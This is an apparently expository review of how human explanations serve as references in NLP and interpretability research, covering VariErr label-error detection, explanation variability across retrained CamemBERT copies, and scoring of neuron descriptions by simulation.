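Two older methods look for label errors using a small model's behaviour while it trains on the labels. Datamaps flags labels to which the model assigns low probability throughout training. Metadata archaeology compares the model's behaviour on each label during training with its behaviour on known errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead read the annotators' explanations and estimated how likely each was to make sense. The table also includes the best result from *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), in which language models wrote their own explanations for the labels and then rated them.

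| Method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Metadata archaeology | 17.7 | 18 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, in *EVADE* | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Label counts from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Label counts from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Peers' "yes" votes, averaged over a label's explanations | 42.2 | 46 |
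| Peers' "yes" votes, added up | 46.5 | 47 |

Peers did best, and GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100. The Llama result doesn't show that language models had got worse by 2025, because Llama had to judge a label by explanations it had generated itself, whereas GPT-4 could read the sentences that the annotators later accepted or withdrew. Models of late 2026 are far better than all of these, so they may have closed the remaining gap to human peers.

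The rule for defining errors favors methods that use label counts. A label is an error only if everyone who explained it fails to validate their own explanation. Annotators failed to validate about 11% of their explanations. If they did so independently, a label with one writer would have an 11% chance of being an error, and a label with two writers about 1%. A method can therefore do well by flagging labels that only one person chose, even if it ignores the reasons given. Adding up peers' votes also reflects label counts, because a label with more explanations can collect more votes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used Datamaps only to break ties in the four annotators' label counts, average precision reached 50.4, the best result in the study.

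With every method in the table, fewer than half of the top 100 labels were errors. For the GPT models and the human votes, nearly all the false alarms were valid labels on sentence pairs with several valid labels. These methods flagged variation as error, the confusion the dataset was designed to study. Part of the shortfall may also come from the target, because even a perfect judge of explanations couldn't fully predict withdrawal if it depends on how strict the writer is.

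Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the human-identified errors improves the training data. They trained two small models on VariErr's labels and compared the models' predictions for other sentence pairs with the labels of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers. Removing the errors made the results worse. For one of the models, BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.584 to 0.550, and the divergence from the crowd's distribution (0 is a perfect match) rose from 0.170 to 0.251.

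The higher divergence may just reflect having fewer labels, since a hundred people rarely all choose the same one. Removing the labels that language models had rejected usually raised divergence too. But it also improved F1 in all 24 comparisons, while removing the labels that humans had identified as errors lowered F1 for both models. Some of the labels that writers withdrew may therefore be ones many other people would choose.

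### Predicting what a hundred people would choose

Labels from 100 people show how opinions on a sentence pair are split, but they are expensive to collect. A few explanations might help a language model estimate that split. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on 341 of VariErr's sentence pairs and examined whether the explanations have to come from people.

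They gave a language model a sentence pair and some explanations, asked it to choose a label, and took the probabilities it assigned to the three options as its estimate. One measure of error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For one VariErr pair, the crowd workers split 72% entailment, 25% neutral and 3% contradiction. If a model predicted 60%, 30% and 10%, the differences would be 12, 5 and 7 points, and the distance would be 0.12.

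| What the model receives with the sentence pair | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| The annotators' labels and explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| One machine-written explanation for each possible label | 0.310 | 0.275 |
| The annotators' labels with machine-written explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |

The four annotators' labels, used directly as an estimate of the crowd's labels, had a distance of 0.296, which is no better than the estimate of a model given no labels. GPT-4o's estimates were clearly closer to the crowd's labels when it was given the explanations as well as the four labels. The explanations did not help a third model, Mixtral.

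Machine-written explanations worked as well as human ones, but only when people had supplied the labels. Without those labels, the model received one argument for each answer and no information about which answers people find convincing. In *EVADE*, language models explained nearly every label, averaging between 2.9 and 3 of the three possible labels per sentence pair, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators.

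For this purpose, people may need to provide only labels, which are much cheaper to collect than explanations. Chen and colleagues got a distance of 0.275 from Llama by matching machine-written explanations to the five labels that MNLI already had for each pair. They also report that the explanations have to be relevant. But equally good predictions don't show that the machine-written explanations contain the same reasons as the annotators' explanations, because two different arguments for "neutral" could shift a model's estimate by the same amount.

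### Learning how one person explains

Other researchers use VariErr to predict the judgments of individual annotators instead of those of a group. The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which teams work on data with conflicting annotations, released VariErr with fixed training and test sets. The task also included a dataset in which four people rated how closely each pair of questions paraphrase each other and explained their ratings.

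Sarumi and colleagues took a classifier from that shared task and added a second model that writes the annotator's explanation. The classifier uses a sentence pair, the annotator's identity and details such as age and nationality to predict which labels that annotator chose. Its F1 score for labels rose from 70.5 to 92.3 with one version of the second model and to 93.9 with another. They credit the explanations for this gain, but their design doesn't support that conclusion. One version reads the classifier's predictions as text, and the other receives the classifier's internal representation while the classifier stays frozen, so the classifier can't learn from the explanations in either version. The test set also has only 50 sentence pairs.

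The generated explanations were less impressive than the labels. For the two versions, their similarity in meaning to the annotator's own explanations averaged 51.0 and 53.4 out of 100. One explanation meant to imitate an annotator ended by listing the classifier's probabilities.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen and colleagues found that a classifier could recognize an annotator from 50 averaged responses. They then trained language models to imitate each of the four annotators. They started with ordinary fine-tuning on about 250 to 280 of the annotator's own labels and explanations. Next, in a step they call cross-annotator preference optimization, they took two people's explanations of the same label for the same sentence pair and trained the model to prefer the target annotator's. The other explanation was less typical of the target annotator but not wrong.

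The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3 4B. The last two columns measure how often a classifier recognizes the intended annotator from 20 outputs, and how often a language-model judge matches a single output to the right annotator. Guessing would give 25% in both.

| Method | Correct labels | Confidence in the right annotator, 20 outputs | Right annotator, one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, with 50 examples | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
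| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. A single imitation is still barely recognizable, while twenty together usually are.

Two people also checked the imitations for 50 sentence pairs, judging whether the target annotator might plausibly have written each explanation. The reported kappa of 0.65 measures agreement between these two raters, not the quality of the explanations. They approved 45.5% and 46.0% of the explanations after preference training, and 43.5% and 45.5% after fine-tuning alone. With 200 decisions per method, that is a difference of four explanations for the first rater and one for the second. The raters differed much more on the prompted model, approving 27.0% and 45.0%. They didn't rate the annotators' real explanations this way, so we don't know what approval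 rate a perfect imitation would get.

### What predictable habits mean for a reference

If people explain in predictable ways, a reference explanation contains information about its writer as well as about the sentence pair. The habits of VariErr's annotators go beyond obvious features of style. After Chen and colleagues removed what they could predict from features such as length, punctuation and hedging words, their classifier still recognized the annotators from groups of 20 responses 98% of the time. The classifier's input also included the labels, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, so the habits it detected include preferences for certain labels. As with LiveNLI's annotators, such habits don't average out when the same few people explain more items, so a benchmark meant to represent people in general needs more writers.

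A model can also raise its score by learning the writer's habits. On VariErr, overlap in wording with the target annotator's explanations rose from 0.20 with the best prompt to 0.28 with fine-tuning. Some of the increase probably came from better label predictions, but fine-tuning also taught the model how each annotator writes. With looser rules for choosing the preference pairs, another small model wrote explanations that were slightly easier to recognize as the target annotators' than the annotators' own. It had somewhat exaggerated their habits, which is undesirable in a model that is supposed to explain its own output.

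Predictability is also no evidence that a reason is good. If an annotator always treated missing information as a contradiction, a model could easily learn the habit. The annotator would probably approve the same reasoning a month later, so self-validation would classify it as variation, and only other people would object. Self-validation is better at catching slips. In the Jesuit pair, for example, one explanation says that "the speaker does not understand", but neither sentence has a speaker, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

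## Forty-two readers and one hundred models: comparing how much explanations vary

Much of the research so far scores one machine explanation against human ones that vary. But machine explanations vary too, since retraining the same model on the same data can change its explanation of a text even when its label stays the same. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, measured both kinds of variation on the same texts, using 42 readers and 100 copies of one model.

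They started with the opening lines of 60 French-language articles, half news and half opinion, from four Belgian news outlets. For each excerpt, 26 journalism students chose a label, news or opinion, and highlighted the text that had led them to it. They used yellow for slightly important text, orange for important and red for very important.

All 26 students agreed on only 16 of the 60 excerpts. From these, the researchers randomly picked five news and five opinion excerpts and gave them to 16 more people, including lawyers and IT specialists. The newcomers agreed less. Six people called one news excerpt, News 2, an opinion piece, and all six must have been newcomers because every student had chosen "news". The students may therefore have agreed partly because of their shared training.

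The model was CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters. The researchers trained 100 copies of the same pretrained version on the same 8,000 articles. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets random details of training such as the order of the articles. All 100 copies correctly labeled eight of the ten excerpts. Four copies mislabeled Opin 3, and 57 labeled Opin 2 "news", although all 42 readers called it opinion. The researchers compared only explanations of the correct label, so Opin 2 has 43 machine explanations instead of 100.

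### Tracing an output back to the words

The researchers explained the models' outputs using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network. LRP gives the output a relevance of 1 and divides it among the neurons in the last layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the words.

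Suppose one neuron in a tiny network contributes 60% of the output "opinion" and another contributes 40%. The first responds only to the word "absurd", and the second responds equally to "absurd" and "however". "Absurd" then gets a relevance of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and "however" gets 0.2.

LRP always gives the same explanation for the same model and text, but many other methods don't. LIME, for example, hides random combinations of the input, so two runs on one model can produce different explanations. SHAP can vary too. To estimate how much each piece of information contributed, it replaces other pieces with values from a random sample of data. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model refuses someone a loan. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same model and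 applicant ranks savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

If Bogaert and colleagues had used a method whose explanations change from run to run, they couldn't have told how much of the variation came from the models and how much from the method. They also left out explanations that language models write themselves, because one model can give different reasons each time. But a method can also give the same wrong explanation every time. They assume that LRP is faithful enough to be informative, but concede that it isn't perfectly faithful.

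### A score for how alike explanations are

Each explanation becomes a list of numbers, one per word. For readers, an unmarked word counts as 0 and the three colours as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. The similarity score, which Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, had proposed earlier, compares each explanation with the average of all the others:

Similarity = (1/m) Σ r(aₛ, ā₋ₛ)

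Here m is the number of explanations, aₛ is one of them, and ā₋ₛ is the average of the rest. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores overall level, so r is still 1 if the only difference between two models is that one scores every word 0.1 higher.

With two explanations, the score is the correlation between them. Annotators A and B of the first film review marked three words each and had two in common, which gives a score of 0.52. If a third person marked the same words as A, the score would be 0.76.

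These scores are higher than the agreement between individuals because averaging removes individual quirks. In the example with three people, the similarity score is 0.76, but pairs of highlights correlate at only 0.68 on average. The difference can be much larger in big groups. If every pair among 100 explanations correlated at 0.25, the similarity score would be about 0.5.

The researchers calculated the score once with all words and once with only the top word of each explanation, setting the others to 0. Readers often marked several words in their strongest colour, so the researchers treated each of these words in turn as the top word and averaged the results.

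### Readers agree on the top words, models on the whole text

The published results are mostly plots, so they give few exact figures. Bogaert's thesis, *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (2025), includes the same experiment and adds a score of 0.62 for readers on Opin 2.

| | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All words, news | slightly lower than for opinion | about 0.6 to 0.8 |
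| All words, opinion | 0.62 on Opin 2 | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Top word only | lower than for all words | much lower than for all words |

Readers gave the most similar explanations for two opinion pieces, Opin 2 and Opin 3, so their agreement on the other eight excerpts can't have been above 0.62. These two were also the only excerpts where the models disagreed with each other on the label.

The models generally agreed with each other more than the readers did when all words counted, but less when only the top word counted. The models' score rose as the researchers included more words from each explanation, and levelled off at about 20 words for opinion and 60 for news. The excerpts are 69 to 129 words and word parts long, so much of the models' agreement on news concerned words that weren't among their most important.

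Readers and models also tended to mark different parts of the text. Readers highlighted a few long passages, while LRP spread relevance over many separate words. In News 2, readers mostly marked sources, dates and figures, whereas the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "comments". In Opin 1, readers marked judgmental verbs such as "mock", while the models gave more weight to connectives such as "however" and "because".

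### Converting machine scores to the readers' scale

Readers could only leave a word unmarked or choose one of three strengths, but LRP can give a word any score from 0 to 1. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted the LRP scores in two ways. One used equal steps, so scores up to 0.25 counted as unmarked and scores above 0.75 as very important. The other set separate cut-offs for each excerpt, so each strength covered as many words as it did in the readers' highlights.

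Both conversions raised the models' score for the top word and lowered it for all words, which brought the models closer to the readers. The second conversion had the larger effect. After it, readers and models no longer differed significantly on five excerpts (News 2, News 5 and Opin 1, 4 and 5). On the other three news excerpts, the models' explanations were still more alike than the readers'. The results for Opin 2 and Opin 3 are harder to interpret because the models did not all predict the same label.

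Ties may explain part of the change. Suppose one model scores "absurd" 0.90 and "unbearable" 0.88, and another reverses the scores. The models have different top words, but after conversion both rate both words as very important. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that ties can raise correlations without any deeper resemblance. The readers' stronger agreement on top words may have a similar cause, since their scale let them put several words in first place.

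In the abstract, the researchers write that conversion makes the machine explanations more similar to human ones. However, their score measures agreement among readers or among models, not between readers and models, and two groups can vary by the same amount while marking different words. When the researchers compared average explanations by eye, the converted versions looked almost the same as the originals. Only versions that kept just the strongest words looked clearly more like the readers' highlights.

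They also suggest that adapting machine explanations to human patterns could make them more plausible without making them less faithful. But nobody asked readers whether the converted explanations were more convincing, and Bogaert writes in the thesis that conversion does reduce faithfulness. The thesis is more persuasive on this point, because an explanation no longer describes only the model if the number of words in red depends on how many the readers marked.

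### The Rashomon effect

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can predict equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues had already found that copies of CamemBERT with similar accuracy gave different explanations. A simpler model based on linguistic features always gave the same explanation but was less accurate.

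Because of this effect, there is no single machine explanation to compare with a human reference. Suppose two equally accurate copies of a model both label an excerpt "news". LRP ranks the quotation marks first for one copy and the word "comments" first for the other. If the reference highlights "comments", the second copy scores higher, although the two differ only in random details of training. Most researchers choose a seed arbitrarily, so they could have reported either score.

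Each copy still has its own LRP explanation, and someone who uses one copy can reasonably ask why it made its decision. The problem arises when researchers draw conclusions from a single copy about a type of model or an explanation method. They could average the explanations of many copies, but the average might not describe how any of them works.

Different explanations might also come from flaws in LRP rather than real differences between models. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this with ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". The name alone determined the label, and all 100 models they compared got every label right. The LRP explanations were almost identical, with high relevance only for the name. So LRP doesn't produce much variation when only one word can matter.

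In other versions of the test, however, shuffling the words made explanations slightly less stable, although word order was irrelevant to the task. In the thesis, adding a full stop to every sentence also lowered stability and shifted relevance to the last word. Some variation between LRP explanations is therefore unrelated to the features that decide the label.

Explanations from different models can also be similar without showing what identifies a class. When Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with random words, only the absence of "John" identified the second class, and LRP can't highlight a missing word. The similarity score for that class was still about 0.7, partly because models tended to give more relevance to the beginning and end of a sentence. This makes the scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on news harder to interpret. CamemBERT also gave extra weight to the edges of sentences in the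 press excerpts, which may account for some of the similarity between its copies' explanations. The effect could be weaker in longer texts, which Loncour and colleagues didn't test.

### Ten excerpts and one small model

The researchers chose excerpts that all the students had classified the same way, which probably raised agreement among the readers. Such texts are likely to contain obvious clues, and people who see the same clues will highlight similar words. The researchers did not select for agreement among the models, so the readers' lead over the models in agreement on top words could shrink on more typical texts. Selection can't easily explain why the models agreed more than the readers on all words, because it should have had the opposite effect.

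The comparison between news and opinion used five excerpts of each. The difference for readers was small and could come from the particular excerpts chosen. The difference for models has some further support, since Loncour and colleagues also found that stability differed between the two classes in another set of French articles. They found an even larger difference between that task and sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, so scores on one task are a poor guide to scores on another.

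The amount of variation also depends on how researchers train the model. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* compares two ways of adapting CamemBERT, using the seven top-ranked words in a 51-word text for each of 100 copies. When the researchers trained only the final part of the model, which outputs the label, the top words for all the copies came from the same ten words. When they trained the whole model, as in the experiment with readers, most of the words in the text were in the top seven for at least one copy.

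Neither result shows how much explanations would vary for a much larger model. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same NLI instructions as human annotators and treated each output as a participant. The models wrote longer explanations than people did, but their style varied much less. That variation came from using different models, model sizes and settings, not from retraining one model, and style is only one way explanations can differ.

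The experiment therefore can't settle whether people or models generally vary more when they explain. But ten excerpts are enough to show that the answer can depend on whether researchers count every word or only the top one, and that equally trained copies of a model can agree on a label while LRP explains it differently for each. The 2024 study also supports the second result. Researchers who score a model against human highlights can allow for this variation by training several copies and reporting the range of their scores alongside the range among readers.

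## Neuron descriptions: human explanations that can be tested against the model

The annotators in the previous sections saw a text or an image and usually its label, but not a model's internal activity. In other tasks, annotators see inputs together with the activity of one part of a network, often a single neuron, and describe what that part responds to. Their description implies how that part should respond to new inputs, so researchers can test it against the network.

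Suppose a neuron in a language model has these activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an activation of 0 for every other word:

| Snippet | Activation for "stop" |
|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | 10 |
| She won't stop calling me | 8 |
| The bus stop is closed | 0 |
| Drivers must stop at crossings | 0 |

The description "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" fits all four snippets. EleutherAI, an AI research group, uses a similar case to illustrate two kinds of mistake. Here, "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers the last two snippets, and "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the second.

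### MILAN and its 60,000 human descriptions

The largest collection of human descriptions in this area comes from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, some of which classify images and some of which generate them. For each neuron, they found the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three Mechanical Turk workers then each wrote one sentence to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions". Each description took about 30 seconds, and the full collection has about 60,000.

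One neuron received the descriptions "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". All three may suit the same 15 images, but they make different predictions about a picture of a garden hose. Agreement between annotators was low, with average BERTScores from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the model. (These scores are presumably rescaled so that unrelated sentences get about 0, so they aren't comparable with the scores of around 0.87 for e-SNLI explanations.)

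The researchers used the descriptions to train a system called MILAN, which describes neurons automatically. It chooses the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would give the description d for the highlighted regions E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would give it regardless of the neuron. The second term penalizes vague phrases that could describe almost anything.

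The human descriptions also served as references. In the table, MILAN describes neurons from a network it hadn't seen in training. NetDissect is an older method that picks one concept from a fixed list.

| Network and its training images | Agreement between people | NetDissect against people | MILAN against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
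| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions better than people's matched each other, and NetDissect's did about as well as a person's. As with e-SNLI, a likely reason for MILAN's result is that a model trained on human explanations produces typical ones. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and draw on about 1,000 different words, compared with 4.5 and 4,600 for people. MILAN's advantage may also come partly from the number of references, if the researchers compared each machine description with three human ones but each person's with only two.

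Hernandez and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. Later researchers still used the references to rank methods. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for an image-captioning method and 0.382 for its own method. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that existing descriptions, including MILAN's, are poor predictors of how neurons respond to new images.

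Hernandez and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human reference. They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct label written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random labels in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points from 58.8%, whereas deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough for the researchers to find some of the neurons that caused the errors.

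### Scoring a description by simulation

OpenAI turned prediction into a score that researchers can calculate for any description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL and had contractors write descriptions for comparison. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

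1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and select the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. An "explainer", here GPT-4, reads these texts with their activations and writes a short description.
3. A "simulator", also GPT-4, receives the description and further text, but not the real activations. It predicts the neuron's activation for each word.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

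The simulator's prediction is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. For example, if it gives 10 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the prediction is 9.4.

For the "stop" neuron, suppose the simulator predicts 10 for every word that fits a description and 0 for the rest. These are the correlations over all 20 words in the four snippets:

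| Description | Words with a predicted 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 2 | 0.99 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.77 |
| "stop" | 4 | 0.66 |

The first description falls just short of 1 because the real activations are 10 and 8, not 10 and 10.

A person's description goes through the same steps as GPT-4's. OpenAI reports in its announcement of the study that even GPT-4 "gives worse explanations than humans". GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15 and notes that the human descriptions also scored low.

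Simulation tests the contractors' descriptions against the neuron's activity, just as it tests GPT-4's, so a human description can turn out to be wrong. If the contractors' descriptions had been the references, they would have been correct by definition, and GPT-4 would have lost points for every difference from them. The film reviews and sentence pairs differ mainly in that researchers had no comparable way to find out that a plausible human explanation didn't apply to the model.

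Even a good writer can get a low score, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short description may fit them. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that are easier to describe. In one layer, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons.

Correlation also doesn't show whether a description captures what matters for the model's output. A more direct test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the output changes:

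Ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If simulated activations change the output by 0.02 and the average activation changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.60. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, in case the simulator was picking up information that people couldn't use.

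### A human expert against a trained explainer

By 2024, machine descriptions had overtaken human ones on this measure. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 neurons of one type in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared a sample of these descriptions with a human expert's.

Four people described several neurons, and the researchers chose the one with consistently higher scores, a member of their own team, as the expert who would describe 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same kind of examples as the machine, could test drafts on the simulator, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine wrote 25. For each neuron, the researchers kept the highest-scoring description from the expert and from the machine, then scored both again on new texts.

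They used two simulators. They had trained the first for this task, while the second was a larger general model that only received instructions.

| Simulator | Human expert | Machine | Neurons where the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 |
| General model | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 |

The AI explainer had more attempts than the humans, and the first simulator had been trained on descriptions written by a similar AI. The AI explainer still scored higher than the humans with the second simulator, which doesn't have that bias.

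Scores depended more on the simulator than on whether a person or a machine wrote the descriptions. The same human descriptions averaged 0.55 with one simulator and 0.34 with the other, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable. A correct description can score lower because the simulator applies it badly. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that people wouldn't understand, and so give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to people. The expert could revise drafts to raise the score, so even the human descriptions may differ from what a person would write for another person.

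In one example, both descriptions were about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. The machine's description listed "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate" and scored 0.83. The expert's listed "efficiency", "RL", "policy" and several other terms and scored 0.74. A measure of similarity in meaning would probably rate the two as a match. Simulation gave them different scores, but the gap could come more from the choice of sample words than from a better understanding of the neuron.

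The expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing all of them would have taken around 27,500 hours. The automatic method cost under five cents per neuron.

### Choosing the inputs for the test

Scores also depend on which inputs researchers use. If the test for the "stop" neuron had included only the first two snippets, which activate it most, the broad description "stop" would have scored 0.99, the same as the correct description, and the overly narrow one would have scored 0.75. With all four snippets, the narrow description scores higher than the broad one.

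Tests on the highest activations therefore favour descriptions that are too broad. This is also true when people do the checking. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking raters whether a description fits a neuron's top inputs measures only recall, because the raters never see inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

A stricter test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its description and only on those. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions from OpenAI's study and found high error rates even among the highest-confidence descriptions.

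Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both added random texts, which helps, but random texts rarely include the most informative cases. For example, few random sentences contain "bus stop", so they are unlikely to show that "stop" is too broad a description.

Purely random samples can also miss the rare words that activate a unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of words. About 90% of random 1,000-word samples would include neither, so a description that mentioned only Socrates could pass the test.

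### Current evaluations and the role of people

Many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note that there can be millions of features, too many for people to interpret one by one, and propose five scores that take less compute than simulation.

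According to Zhang and Wang, the standard procedure in late 2026 is still to have one language model write a description and another use it to predict the feature's behaviour on new inputs. They add that the result depends on the choice of models and inputs, and on how finely researchers divide concepts. A simple average over all features can be misleading because, in the hundreds of autoencoders they examined, the features that contributed most to the activity tended to be the hardest to interpret.

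Neuronpedia, a public database of features, includes a score that addresses the bias towards top activations. A language model is given a feature's description and a text with some words marked, and predicts whether those words should activate the feature. The active examples come from the whole range of activation, and the inactive ones have random words marked.

None of these methods needs a human description as a reference. People now do other tasks, such as judging whether a description applies to particular inputs. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), three crowd workers per neuron judged 180 inputs, which were not limited to those with the highest activations. The paper estimates that the resulting correlations would still be off by about 20% to 25%, depending on how the workers' answers were combined, and notes that raters without expertise may favour simpler descriptions. *CoSy* (2024)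 avoids human raters by having an image generator make pictures from a description and testing whether the neuron responds to them.

Human descriptions remain useful as a comparison. To make this comparison, some researchers build artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they know in advance. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for these neurons, judges clearly preferred descriptions by MAIA, a system that runs its own experiments on a network, to those by MILAN, but only slightly preferred them to human descriptions.

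### Several explanations that pass the same test

A description can get a perfect score without being the only correct one. "The word 'stop' after a negative word" fits the four snippets as well as the description with "don't" and "won't". Researchers could tell the two apart by testing the neuron on a sentence such as "They never stop talking."

Other pairs of descriptions predict the same activations, so activations can't separate them. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be part of a count of sentences. To tell which, researchers would have to examine how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

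Examining causes may still leave several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical tasks so that they could list every possible explanation. One network learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0.

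The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85, and the activations of each could be interpreted as about 536 different sequences of logical steps on average. They then took two possible procedures for the task and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the procedure and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both procedures passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons.

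The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four tasks. The result shows that more than one explanation can pass strict tests, including tests that intervene in the network. It doesn't show how often a neuron in a large model has several equally good descriptions, because these networks were far smaller than language models and the explanations described whole procedures instead of single neurons.

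Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a model, because any explanation that makes this possible is good enough. Even then, a single human description would be a poor reference, because scoring against it would penalize other descriptions that predict the network equally well.

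## What a human explanation is evidence of

Researchers can check a description of a neuron against the neuron and find that it is wrong. For reviews and sentence pairs, it is less clear what a human explanation describes. Suppose a hotel review reads, "Dirty room, rude staff. Posted from my phone." A model labels it negative using only the last four words, because most of the reviews posted from phones in its training data were complaints. An annotator also labels it negative, mainly because of a one-star rating next to it, but marks "Dirty room, rude staff" as the reason.

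Whether the annotator's explanation is true depends on what it is about:

| What the explanation might be about | Is it true here? |
|---|---|
| How the model reached its output | No. The model used "Posted from my phone". |
| How the annotator reached a judgment | Mostly not. The annotator relied on the star. |
| What makes the label correct | Yes. Dirt and rudeness are reasons to complain. |
| What people find convincing | Probably, but only other readers can settle it. |

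### How the model reached its output

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human explanations should not be used to test faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation describes a model's reasoning correctly, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they can't write a correct explanation to serve as the reference. They can only give their own view of how a model should treat the input, and a machine explanation scores higher the more closely it matches that view.

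Scoring explanations against human highlights can favor the worse method, and the hotel review is an example. An accurate explanation method marks "Posted from my phone", which shares no words with the annotator's highlight, so its F1 is 0. Another method ignores the model and marks every word on a list of unpleasant words. It marks "Dirty" and "rude" and gets an F1 of 0.67. A developer who chose by score would keep the word list, which could never reveal that the model relies on mentions of phones. The accurate method would have revealed this, and the developer could then have tested it by changing "phone" to "laptop" and checking whether the label changed.

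Jacovi and Goldberg give a legal example of why this matters. A judge sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on a reason the model never used.

They also reject the less direct method of measuring whether explanations help users do better at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although no highlight accurately describes the model.

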